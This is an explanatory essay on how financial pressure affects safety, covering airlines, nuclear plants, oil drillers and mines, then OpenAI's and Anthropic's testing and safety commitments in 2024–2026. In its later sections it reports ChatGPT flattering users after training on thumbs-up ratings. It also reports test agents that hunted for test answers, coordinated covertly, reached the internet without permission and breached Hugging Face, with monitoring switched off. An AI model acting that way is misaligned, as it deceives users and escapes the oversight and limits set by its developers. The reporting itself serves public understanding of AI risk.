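An airline whose operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) had 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that would be 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The relationship was stronger and more precisely estimated when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, which makes it harder to attribute the relationship to good managers producing both profits and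 safe flights.

The two findings are compatible. Rose compared airlines after removing whatever affected all of them in a given year, while the falling accident rate reflects better aircraft and other industry-wide improvements. Deregulation also freed fares but left the FAA's safety rules in place. The overall trend can't rule out that accidents may have fallen faster without deregulation.

The link between profits and accidents seemed strongest among the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect for the largest. Possible reasons are that the FAA watches large airlines more closely or that large airlines can borrow more easily in a bad year. The accident data were too sparse to establish that small and large airlines differed, so Rose also used reports from 1981 to 1986 of incidents, which are hazardous events that stopped short of an accident. For small airlines, each extra percentage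 point of profit margin was associated with 4 to 8% fewer reported incidents, while large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable. But airlines vary in how honestly they report incidents, so some of this difference may reflect reporting rather than safety.

A later study suggests that an airline's accident risk depends on how close it is to its profit target, as well as on how profitable it is. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes research on 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. They were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% that an airline's performance differed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. That fits Caskey and Ozel's results, since a company that is certain to miss its target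 gains little by cutting costs to reach it. It is harder to reconcile with Rose's, but the two could both hold, because an airline can have thin margins every year and still meet its target exactly.

### When an accident stops the money

Nuclear power provides the best-known evidence against a simple link between profit-seeking and danger. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of America's reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, while the new owners sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers worried that the buyers would neglect safety.

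Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) used the same difference-in-differences method as the OxyContin research to compare reactors that were sold with those that weren't. It found that safety, if anything, improved after the sales. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also generated much more electricity, which one might expect to increase the danger.

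Lei and Tsai's *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) re-examined the unplanned shutdowns and reported problems with the data and methods. After correcting these, they found a much smaller improvement, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman's *Comment* (2019) responds to their criticisms. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, their results cast doubt on the improvement but don't show that selling the reactors made them more dangerous.

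Hausman thinks the explanation is that a reactor costs little to run once built, so an owner selling at market prices loses a lot of profit each day it stands idle. The owner of a hypothetical 1,000-megawatt reactor that earns $20 per megawatt-hour above its running costs would lose $14.4 million in a 30-day shutdown. If $1 million of extra maintenance lowers the chance of such a shutdown by ten percentage points, it saves $1.44 million on average, so a profit-seeking owner should pay for it. A utility that can pass its costs on to customers has less reason to do so.

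This incentive disappears if the price of electricity falls far enough. If the reactor earns only $10 per megawatt-hour above its running costs, the maintenance saves $720,000, which is less than it costs. Hausman warns that an owner about to close a plant may skip repairs, because there are no future profits to protect.

The fear of lost sales also does too little to prevent a catastrophe, because the owners' liability is limited. Hausman argues that reactors always need a strict regulator, partly for this reason and partly because the incentive to avoid shutdowns depends on someone being willing to order an unsafe plant to close. Her study couldn't measure the risk of a catastrophe directly.

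The wish to keep a plant running encouraged care at reactors but a dangerous shortcut at the Texas City refinery, because a reactor's owner pays for small mistakes sooner. A malfunction that shuts down a reactor costs the owner money that day. At Texas City, crews overfilled the tower for years without any financial loss, and doing so helped them avoid a shutdown.

### Drillers that could walk away

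Small oil companies in Texas provide a direct test of Shavell's argument that firms take too little care when they can't pay for the harm they cause. A law passed in 2001 required every driller to post a bond, which in effect insured against environmental damage that a bankrupt company would leave behind. Insurers charged more to drillers with bad records or weak finances.

The rule took effect in March 2002, and each driller had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. The state had assigned the renewal months, so drillers couldn't choose when the rule applied to them. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used these staggered dates to separate the rule's effects from those of oil prices and other changes.

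Many of the smallest companies gave up, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*:

| Size of driller | Left the industry in the year before the rule | Left in the rule's first year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

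After the rule took effect, the number of unplugged wells that companies leaving the industry abandoned to the state fell from about 16 a month to about three. The rate of rule violations fell by about 23%. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), violations of water-protection rules dropped among small drillers but hardly changed among large ones. Part of the improvement came from the worst operators leaving, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records.

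This is some of the strongest evidence that finances affect safety, because the timing of the rule did not depend on how careful a company was. It is less useful for judging a company like BP, since four-fifths of the Texas drillers had revenues of less than about $1 million a year, and most of the harm came from leaking or abandoned wells rather than explosions.

Large companies can still benefit from other firms' limited liability by selling hazardous assets to those firms. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman tracked hundreds of thousands of oil and gas wells in four states for their 2026 working paper, *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*. Wells that no longer earned much were especially likely to pass to companies with lower revenues. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) reports that wells that had recently changed hands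 were five percentage points less likely to be plugged. Plugging a well typically costs between $22,000 and $180,000.

Some of these sales have an innocent explanation, since a small company with lower costs can keep an old well running profitably. If that were the only reason for the sales, the wells should produce more afterward than similar wells that weren't sold, but Armitage and colleagues found that they produced about the same.

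### What kind of pressure, and who can resist it

Studies of debt suggest that companies become less safe when they run short of money. Yet the Texas City refinery had its most profitable year in 2004, and Boeing was struggling to build aircraft fast enough when its staff complained about the pace at Renton. Research on American metal mines helps explain how rich companies can also become less safe.

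When the world price of a metal rises, a mine has more cash to spend on safety, but every hour it stops for maintenance also costs it more in lost sales. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that price rises substantially increased injuries and safety violations. When a mine received more cash without its output becoming more valuable, injuries fell. Work can therefore become more dangerous both when money is short and when delays are expensive, and in the mines the expense of delay mattered more. Delay was also expensive on the Deepwater Horizon, where each day cost $1 million, so BP had a strong reason not to wait for another test even though it could afford to.

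The effect also depends on who pays for an injury and how soon. Caskey and Ozel found that narrowly meeting a forecast did less harm in states where employers paid more to insure against injuries, and at companies with many government contracts, since agencies often refuse bids from firms with poor safety records. The Texas bond similarly made drillers pay in advance for damage they might otherwise have left to the public.

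The effect can also be weaker when someone has the power to refuse managers' demands. UCLA Anderson Review reports that, among companies that had just met a forecast, workplaces in heavily unionised industries had injury rates more than 6% lower than those in less unionised industries. Unions negotiate safety rules and workload limits, and can complain when managers break them. The comparison can't prove that unions caused the difference, because unionised industries differ from others in many ways.

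Most of the effects in these studies are between 5 and 15%. If pressure raised the risk of a disaster by 10%, it would account for only about one in eleven disasters at the firms under pressure. But we can't infer the effect on disasters from injury rates, which mostly measure personal safety. The effect on disasters could be much larger, because the conditions that restrain it are often missing. For example, a worker's injury raises the company's insurance premium within a few years, but overfilling a tower costs the company nothing if there is no explosion.

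## OpenAI's release dates and usage targets, 2024–2025

Researchers can't yet run comparisons like these on AI labs, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models and nobody counts the safety tests they shorten. The evidence comes from individual episodes. For OpenAI, it consists of company statements and accounts from named former employees and anonymous insiders.

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research group. In late 2022 it released the chatbot ChatGPT as a rough demonstration, and it quickly became popular with consumers. By November 2025 ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users and investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion, but the company needed billions more for chips, data centres and staff. These figures come from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report based on interviews with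 more than 40 current and former employees.

### One week to test GPT-4o

In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping people build biological weapons. It set up a preparedness team to look for catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the first big model the team could test with its new procedure.

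Three people told the Washington Post anonymously that some safety staff had felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. According to the Post's report, carried by the Sun Journal, the company invited employees to a launch party before testing had begun.

A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that the tests took a single week. He said that was enough time to complete them, though the timing had been "squeezed". In April he had agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed beforehand and had evaluators in several cities ready to start, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the company's Safety Advisory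 Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have little time for its review.

The fallback plan was a sensible protection against schedule pressure because OpenAI could have rejected the newest version of GPT-4o and still launched on time. Its testers therefore had less reason to explain away a bad result than the Deepwater Horizon crew did. But the plan could help only if the testers found the problem within the week, which left little time to look for dangers that nobody had planned for.

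OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future. No public evidence shows that the shortened tests missed a catastrophic risk, and even the employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass.

Days after the launch, Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI and wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike had led the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping far more advanced AI under control. His statement is important evidence about OpenAI's priorities because he was a senior insider speaking under his own name. It is weaker evidence about GPT-4o, since a different team tested that model. Leike's team also had its own dispute with the company.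 Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) cites sources who said the team never received the 20% that the company had promised it.

William Saunders, a former research engineer, also spoke under his own name. He described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. But he left in February 2024, three months before the launch, so he wasn't there for the final week of tests.

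The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, makes more serious allegations. It alleges that OpenAI moved the launch forward to beat a Google release by one day, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. It gives no source for either claim. Its account of the one-week review isn't independent confirmation, because it quotes the same anonymous remark about the launch party that the Post had published. It also quotes an email, taken from a New Yorker article, in which Leike told OpenAI's board that the company put product and revenue first, "with alignment and safety coming third".

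### From months of testing to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing. Eight staff and outside testers said they had "just days" for evaluations that once took several months, according to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). Testing of GPT-4, released in 2023, had lasted six months. One person testing o3, which OpenAI was about to release, blamed commercial demand, as quoted in Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*: "Because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster."

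OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. The claim about automation is plausible for some tests. A computer can put thousands of prepared questions to a model overnight and mark the answers, so a shorter testing period doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI checked less.

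Automation is less helpful when people have to prepare something new for each model. In a fine-tuning test, for example, testers train a copy of the model on specialised material, such as virology, to find out how much a determined person could get it to do. This takes custom data and outside experts. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had committed to such tests but had run them only on an older, less capable model. In its safety report on o3-mini, OpenAI gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the public deserved to know if the company was not keeping its commitment.

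Testers also sometimes worked on a checkpoint, a version of the model that OpenAI was still training. An anonymous former technical employee called it bad practice to release a different model from the one tested. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may usually be true, but two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI found that a few training changes could alter a model's behaviour more than it expected.

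The best evidence of short testing comes from METR, an outside organisation that evaluates models for OpenAI, because it made the complaint under its own name. According to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR wrote that it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and only with simple supporting software. METR thought the model would probably score higher with more testing effort. Hurried tests like this tend to understate what a model can do, which is more dangerous than overstating it.

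### How user ratings taught ChatGPT to flatter

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it praised them excessively. When one person mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. AI researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of the truth or their interests. OpenAI wrote a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

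OpenAI partly shapes its models' behaviour through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a request, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to ChatGPT's answers.

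Thumbs-down ratings often identify real mistakes, but people also like hearing that they are right. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan, and *w* is the share of the total score that comes from user ratings:

total score = (1 − *w*) × main score + *w* × user score

With some invented scores, the weight determines which answer training encourages:

| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
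| Main score | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| User score | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Total if *w* = 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Total if *w* = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The frank answer scores higher until user ratings make up a third of the total. Beyond that share, training pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI described a similar effect when it said it believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem, applied to ChatGPT instead of a worker.

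Besides the user ratings, the update included fresher training data and changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI missed their combined effects, as the FAA had with changes to the 737 MAX.

### Why the tests looked good

Before releasing an update, OpenAI ran what it calls offline evaluations, which test the model on prepared questions in subjects such as maths and coding and check its conversational style. The results looked good, but none of the tests that could delay a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly focused on malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

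OpenAI then ran an A/B test, comparing a small group's reactions to the new version with other users' reactions to the existing one. It looked at thumbs-up ratings, which answers people preferred and how they used ChatGPT. Four employees told the New York Times that users liked the candidate staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The A/B test was a poor check on the training because it measured much the same thing the training rewarded. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would look like an improvement.

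In the last check, which staff called a "vibe check", experienced people talked to the model and judged how it behaved. Some testers said the update felt slightly off. OpenAI acknowledges that it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and that it went ahead because users had responded well.

OpenAI and its employees differ on how clear the warning was. The company wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some were more concerned about tone and style. A member of the Model Behavior team, which ran the vibe check, told the New York Times that HH had felt off to the team, and three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached decision-makers as a formal objection. Either way, OpenAI's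 written rules for its models prohibited sycophancy, as Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025).

No source describes a deadline forcing the decision, so the problem was what OpenAI measured rather than its schedule. Its proxy measures were in one way worse than the injury rate at Texas City, because the hazard itself could raise user approval.

### Withdrawing the update

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the update, HH, was not working as intended. That night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an older version, which took about 24 hours, so most users had HH for less than a week.

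OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, which it said gave more balanced responses. But Altman had just written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates. They also report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Restoring GG looks more like a deliberate trade-off than releasing HH does, since by then Altman had publicly acknowledged the problem, though he had called it annoying rather than dangerous.

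OpenAI had received warnings that its models could be dangerous. In 2020, Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at the company, tested how an earlier model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the New York Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT, and he asked colleagues to investigate.

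The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show what the conversations were like, but not how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, because some of its hundreds of millions of users would have become ill anyway. Researchers have no comparison group equivalent to the triplicate states in the OxyContin study, so they cannot tell what would have happened without ChatGPT.

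Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had also followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so the study doesn't prove that heavy use harmed anyone. But it should have made OpenAI wary of treating frequent use as a sign that people were benefiting from it.

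### Fixes, and a new growth target

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if it could not measure them precisely and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These changes match the causes it had identified. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI now gives testers' doubts more weight, because outsiders never see the updates it decides not to release.

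Outside researchers can test the models that OpenAI releases, and these improved. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, flattered users less and pushed back more against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, and an MIT lab found that it handled simulated crises much better. But Nina Vasan, the psychiatrist who directs the Stanford lab, said it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. That gap is serious because OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. The company said it had since made them more reliable.

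After GPT-5's release, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 of its 800 million, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another 0.15%, or 1.2 million, seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. There is no comparable estimate from the spring, so it is unclear whether the new model reduced these numbers.

Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Four employees with access to OpenAI's internal messages gave this account. Turley confirmed in an interview that the company had begun tracking usage in early 2023, which he said was "controversial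 at the time". OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the practice, saying that people return to products they find useful.

When the goal is daily users, someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as someone who talks to ChatGPT for eight hours, so OpenAI could have met its target by attracting more people with ordinary requests, without making conversations longer. The timing of the target is more worrying than the number, because OpenAI had made its product safer, found that some customers liked it less and was under pressure to win them back. Purdue was under similar pressure after it made OxyContin harder to crush.

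That same month Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax some restrictions. Customers could choose a friendlier personality, and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations. The New York Times report does not show that OpenAI removed its new crisis safeguards to meet the growth target. But OpenAI planned to allow erotica before it knew how this would affect users, and said it would put that question to a new council of outside experts.

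Competitive pressure continued into December, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 during an internal "code red". An executive told Fortune (2025) that the company had worked on the model for many months and that the code red wasn't the reason for releasing it that week. Early customers had been trying it for several weeks, longer than the testers of o3 reportedly had. But Fortune describes these customers as helping to test the model's performance, which is different from testing its safety.

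### The lawsuits

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI for wrongful death. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT sometimes suggested he call a crisis line, but also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions and gave him harmful information. By November, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* notes that the company has denied wrongdoing in past cases.

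The withdrawn update, HH, can't explain Raine's death. Florida's complaint dates his death to the day Altman gave a talk that was online by 15 April, more than a week before OpenAI began releasing HH. The week of testing in May 2024 can't easily explain it either. The preparedness team was looking for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, and OpenAI had changed GPT-4o several times by the time Raine died. Florida links the rushed launch to the deaths because the people who died had used GPT-4o, but more time for those tests might not have exposed the danger. A stronger argument is that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy throughout this period.

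On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and spend more time with it, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking it tested ChatGPT adequately while it undermined safety for profit. California's attorney general filed a similar suit in November, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

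The states share the same lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), so the eight lawsuits are not independent investigations. Iowa's petition also relies partly on the earlier suits by parents (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). OpenAI has admitted that it rewarded user approval and failed to notice the result, but it has not admitted the allegation that it made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose. Internal messages about HH and GG could help a court decide between these accounts.

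OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break. Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* reports that the company retired GPT-4o in February 2026. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that August. All the incidents in the eight states' complaints may predate that version. Common Sense Media found GPT-5 an improvement in 2025, but in October 2026 it said that some of the new protections for teenagers didn't work as intended. It urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product.

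## Safety commitments at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for investors as well as users. Both were reportedly preparing trillion-dollar stock-market listings (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

Anthropic is the harder test of whether financial pressure weakens safety commitments, because its founders wanted it to be the careful company, and it had a safety team before it had a product. Several former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that seven people left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough.

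### Two stock-market plans

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of that day, but had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before a listing, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning was unusually blunt, but warning of a risk in a prospectus doesn't commit a company to act on it. Companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves if shareholders later complain that they weren't told.

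Anthropic now also has quarterly earnings forecasts to meet, the kind of pressure that Caskey and Ozel linked to workplace injuries. But Anthropic has been public for little more than two weeks, so there is no evidence yet of how it will respond.

OpenAI's spending plans are very large. In August, Fortune reported that its data-centre deal with the chipmaker Nvidia was $145 billion smaller than earlier reports had indicated. That difference alone equals 29% of investors' valuation of OpenAI nine months earlier. A company spending this much has to keep raising money or selling more, so holding back a new model is expensive.

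### The promise Anthropic gave up

An AI lab's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do.

Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026 and dropped the promise to stop on its own. It committed instead to publishing safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks, and separately set out what it thought the whole industry should do. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) describes this as a downgrade made under competitive pressure.

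Anthropic also cited competitors in its explanation, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

Whether a pause by Anthropic would reduce the risk of catastrophe depends on how much it would speed up less careful rivals. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's work carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and a less careful rival's carries 3%. If Anthropic pauses and the rival continues as before, the total risk falls from about 4% to 3%. But Anthropic's customers and engineers might move to the rival and help it go faster. If that raises the rival's risk to 4%, the pause achieves nothing, and if it raises the risk further, the pause does harm. Nobody has measured how much a rival would speed up, so it is unclear whether a pause would reduce the total risk.

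Any lab can also make this argument at any time. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to stop is most useful when stopping means falling behind. The revision is the clearest case at either lab of a safety commitment giving way to competition.

Anthropic made this change openly and gave its reasons, which was not true of the drift at NASA or the skipped checks at Texas City. There is no evidence that it skipped a particular test as a result. It was also still willing to lose business over some of its principles. Voss reports that the Pentagon blacklisted the company at around the same time because it refused to let its technology be used for autonomous weapons.

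### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI's safety framework is called the Preparedness Framework, and its Preparedness team had a single week to test GPT-4o in 2024. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to the newspaper's account, relayed in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had given responsibility for biological and cyber risks to senior staff in existing teams, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. The company described the change as streamlining before its listing.

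OpenAI disputed the story the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin's publication, The Next Web, admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

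The two accounts largely agree about who does the work. They disagree about whether specialists in different teams, all answering to one executive, still amount to a Preparedness team. Constantin objects that no single team now sees all the findings. That would be a loss, because some dangers appear only when someone puts separate findings together, as with the changes to the 737 MAX. Jain could still put them together if they all reach her, but one executive has less time for it than a team.

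OpenAI continued its assessments after the reported break-up. Soon afterwards, on 7 August, it concluded that its next model, Astra, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the framework, so it tightened its monitoring of the model.

Only the word "streamlining" links the reorganisation to the listing in the two accounts. It suggests that OpenAI considered investors when it chose the timing, but neither account identifies a test that the company dropped or shortened.

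### Six weeks of warnings

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out a task by taking many actions on a computer. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, and the agents searched for the answers to the test. They downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

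Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble about six weeks earlier. Agents that were supposed to work separately had begun using an internal software system as a message board. Some agents had also accessed the internet during tests in which OpenAI had not allowed it.

| Date | Who saw something | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
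| 27 June | On-call staff traced a security alert to agents using the board | They decided the test did not need to stop |
| 4–8 July | The security team responded to an outage that the agents had caused | It fixed and rebuilt the system, and tests resumed |
| 19–20 July | Staff investigated another alert | They began stopping the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face |

The dates come from The Next Web and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives the same account of the late May and June warnings.

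OpenAI dates the first unauthorised internet access to 26 May, so somebody noticed it within days, but the information didn't reach the people who needed it. When the internal system failed on 4 July, the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or see what the agents' communication meant. They treated the outage as an ordinary security problem. The security team closed a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the messages. By 8 July the agents had started a new board, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face.

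People at Boeing and the FAA failed to pass on information about MCAS in much the same way. But Boeing's staff had a financial reason to keep quiet, and no comparable motive has come to light at OpenAI.

OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag worrying plans. They might have made up for the poor communication, but OpenAI had not switched them on for these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. According to an anonymous OpenAI employee cited in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default.

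The same employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while" and that staff always tried to patch the weakness a model had used. Nobody seems to have declared the breakouts acceptable, as with the missing removal records at Boeing's Renton factory, but staff fixed each one and continued working.

### Was money to blame?

No source ties OpenAI's failure to act on these warnings to financial pressure. OpenAI's account doesn't mention a deadline, a budget or a planned launch. The model mainly responsible was for internal research, and OpenAI did not intend to release it. The headline of Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* (2026) blames that clash for the state of the whole industry, a much broader claim than that someone kept a test running to save money.

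Cost could have influenced two decisions. Before the breach, OpenAI monitored only the work it considered most dangerous, apparently to use limited computing power where it would do the most good, and it decided that these tests did not need monitoring. The company estimates that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. The on-call staff who let the test continue in June may also have been reluctant to interrupt expensive research, though no source explains their decision.

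Nobody outside OpenAI has yet looked for this kind of evidence the way Congress did at Boeing. The outside researchers who investigated the incident studied why the models misbehaved, not how the company set its budgets. Company emails could still contain such evidence. Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena, and 15 states had already told it to preserve its documents, The Next Web reports.

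### A new rule for stopping

OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in how it handled early warnings contributed to the incident. It wrote that some of the signals "should have triggered an earlier response", though in its technical report, published the same day, it said only that they "could have".

It promised clearer rules about when staff must report a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It also required monitoring for all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools.

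The most important change is that uncertainty about the most serious alerts is now a reason to pause a test. In June, staff could decide an alert wasn't serious enough and let the test continue. Under the new rule, the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. NASA and Purdue did the opposite with the O-rings and suspect doctors, carrying on unless someone could show that they should stop.

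The rule still relies on people to stop costly work, possibly in the middle of the night. OpenAI says it eventually wants the most severe alerts to shut the activity down automatically. Figures on how often staff have paused a run under the rule or dismissed an alert would be useful, but OpenAI gave none when it announced the change.

### Pauses at both labs

OpenAI then paused some training, a step that financial pressure should have discouraged. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other tests and training jobs on Astra. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability.

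OpenAI said the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount. Two weeks is short, but the company meant to sell these models and was preparing a listing.

About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, Nolan reports. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic had also been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April, before the summer's incidents. In February, it had given up its promise to pause, and pausing anyway counts in its favour. But without the promise, whether it pauses depends on who is in charge and how they feel about the competition at the time.

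Critics thought OpenAI should have acted sooner. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) in July that the models behind the breach might already have crossed a threshold for a temporary pause in development under OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI did restrict the most dangerous research immediately after the incident by stopping its most advanced models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet.

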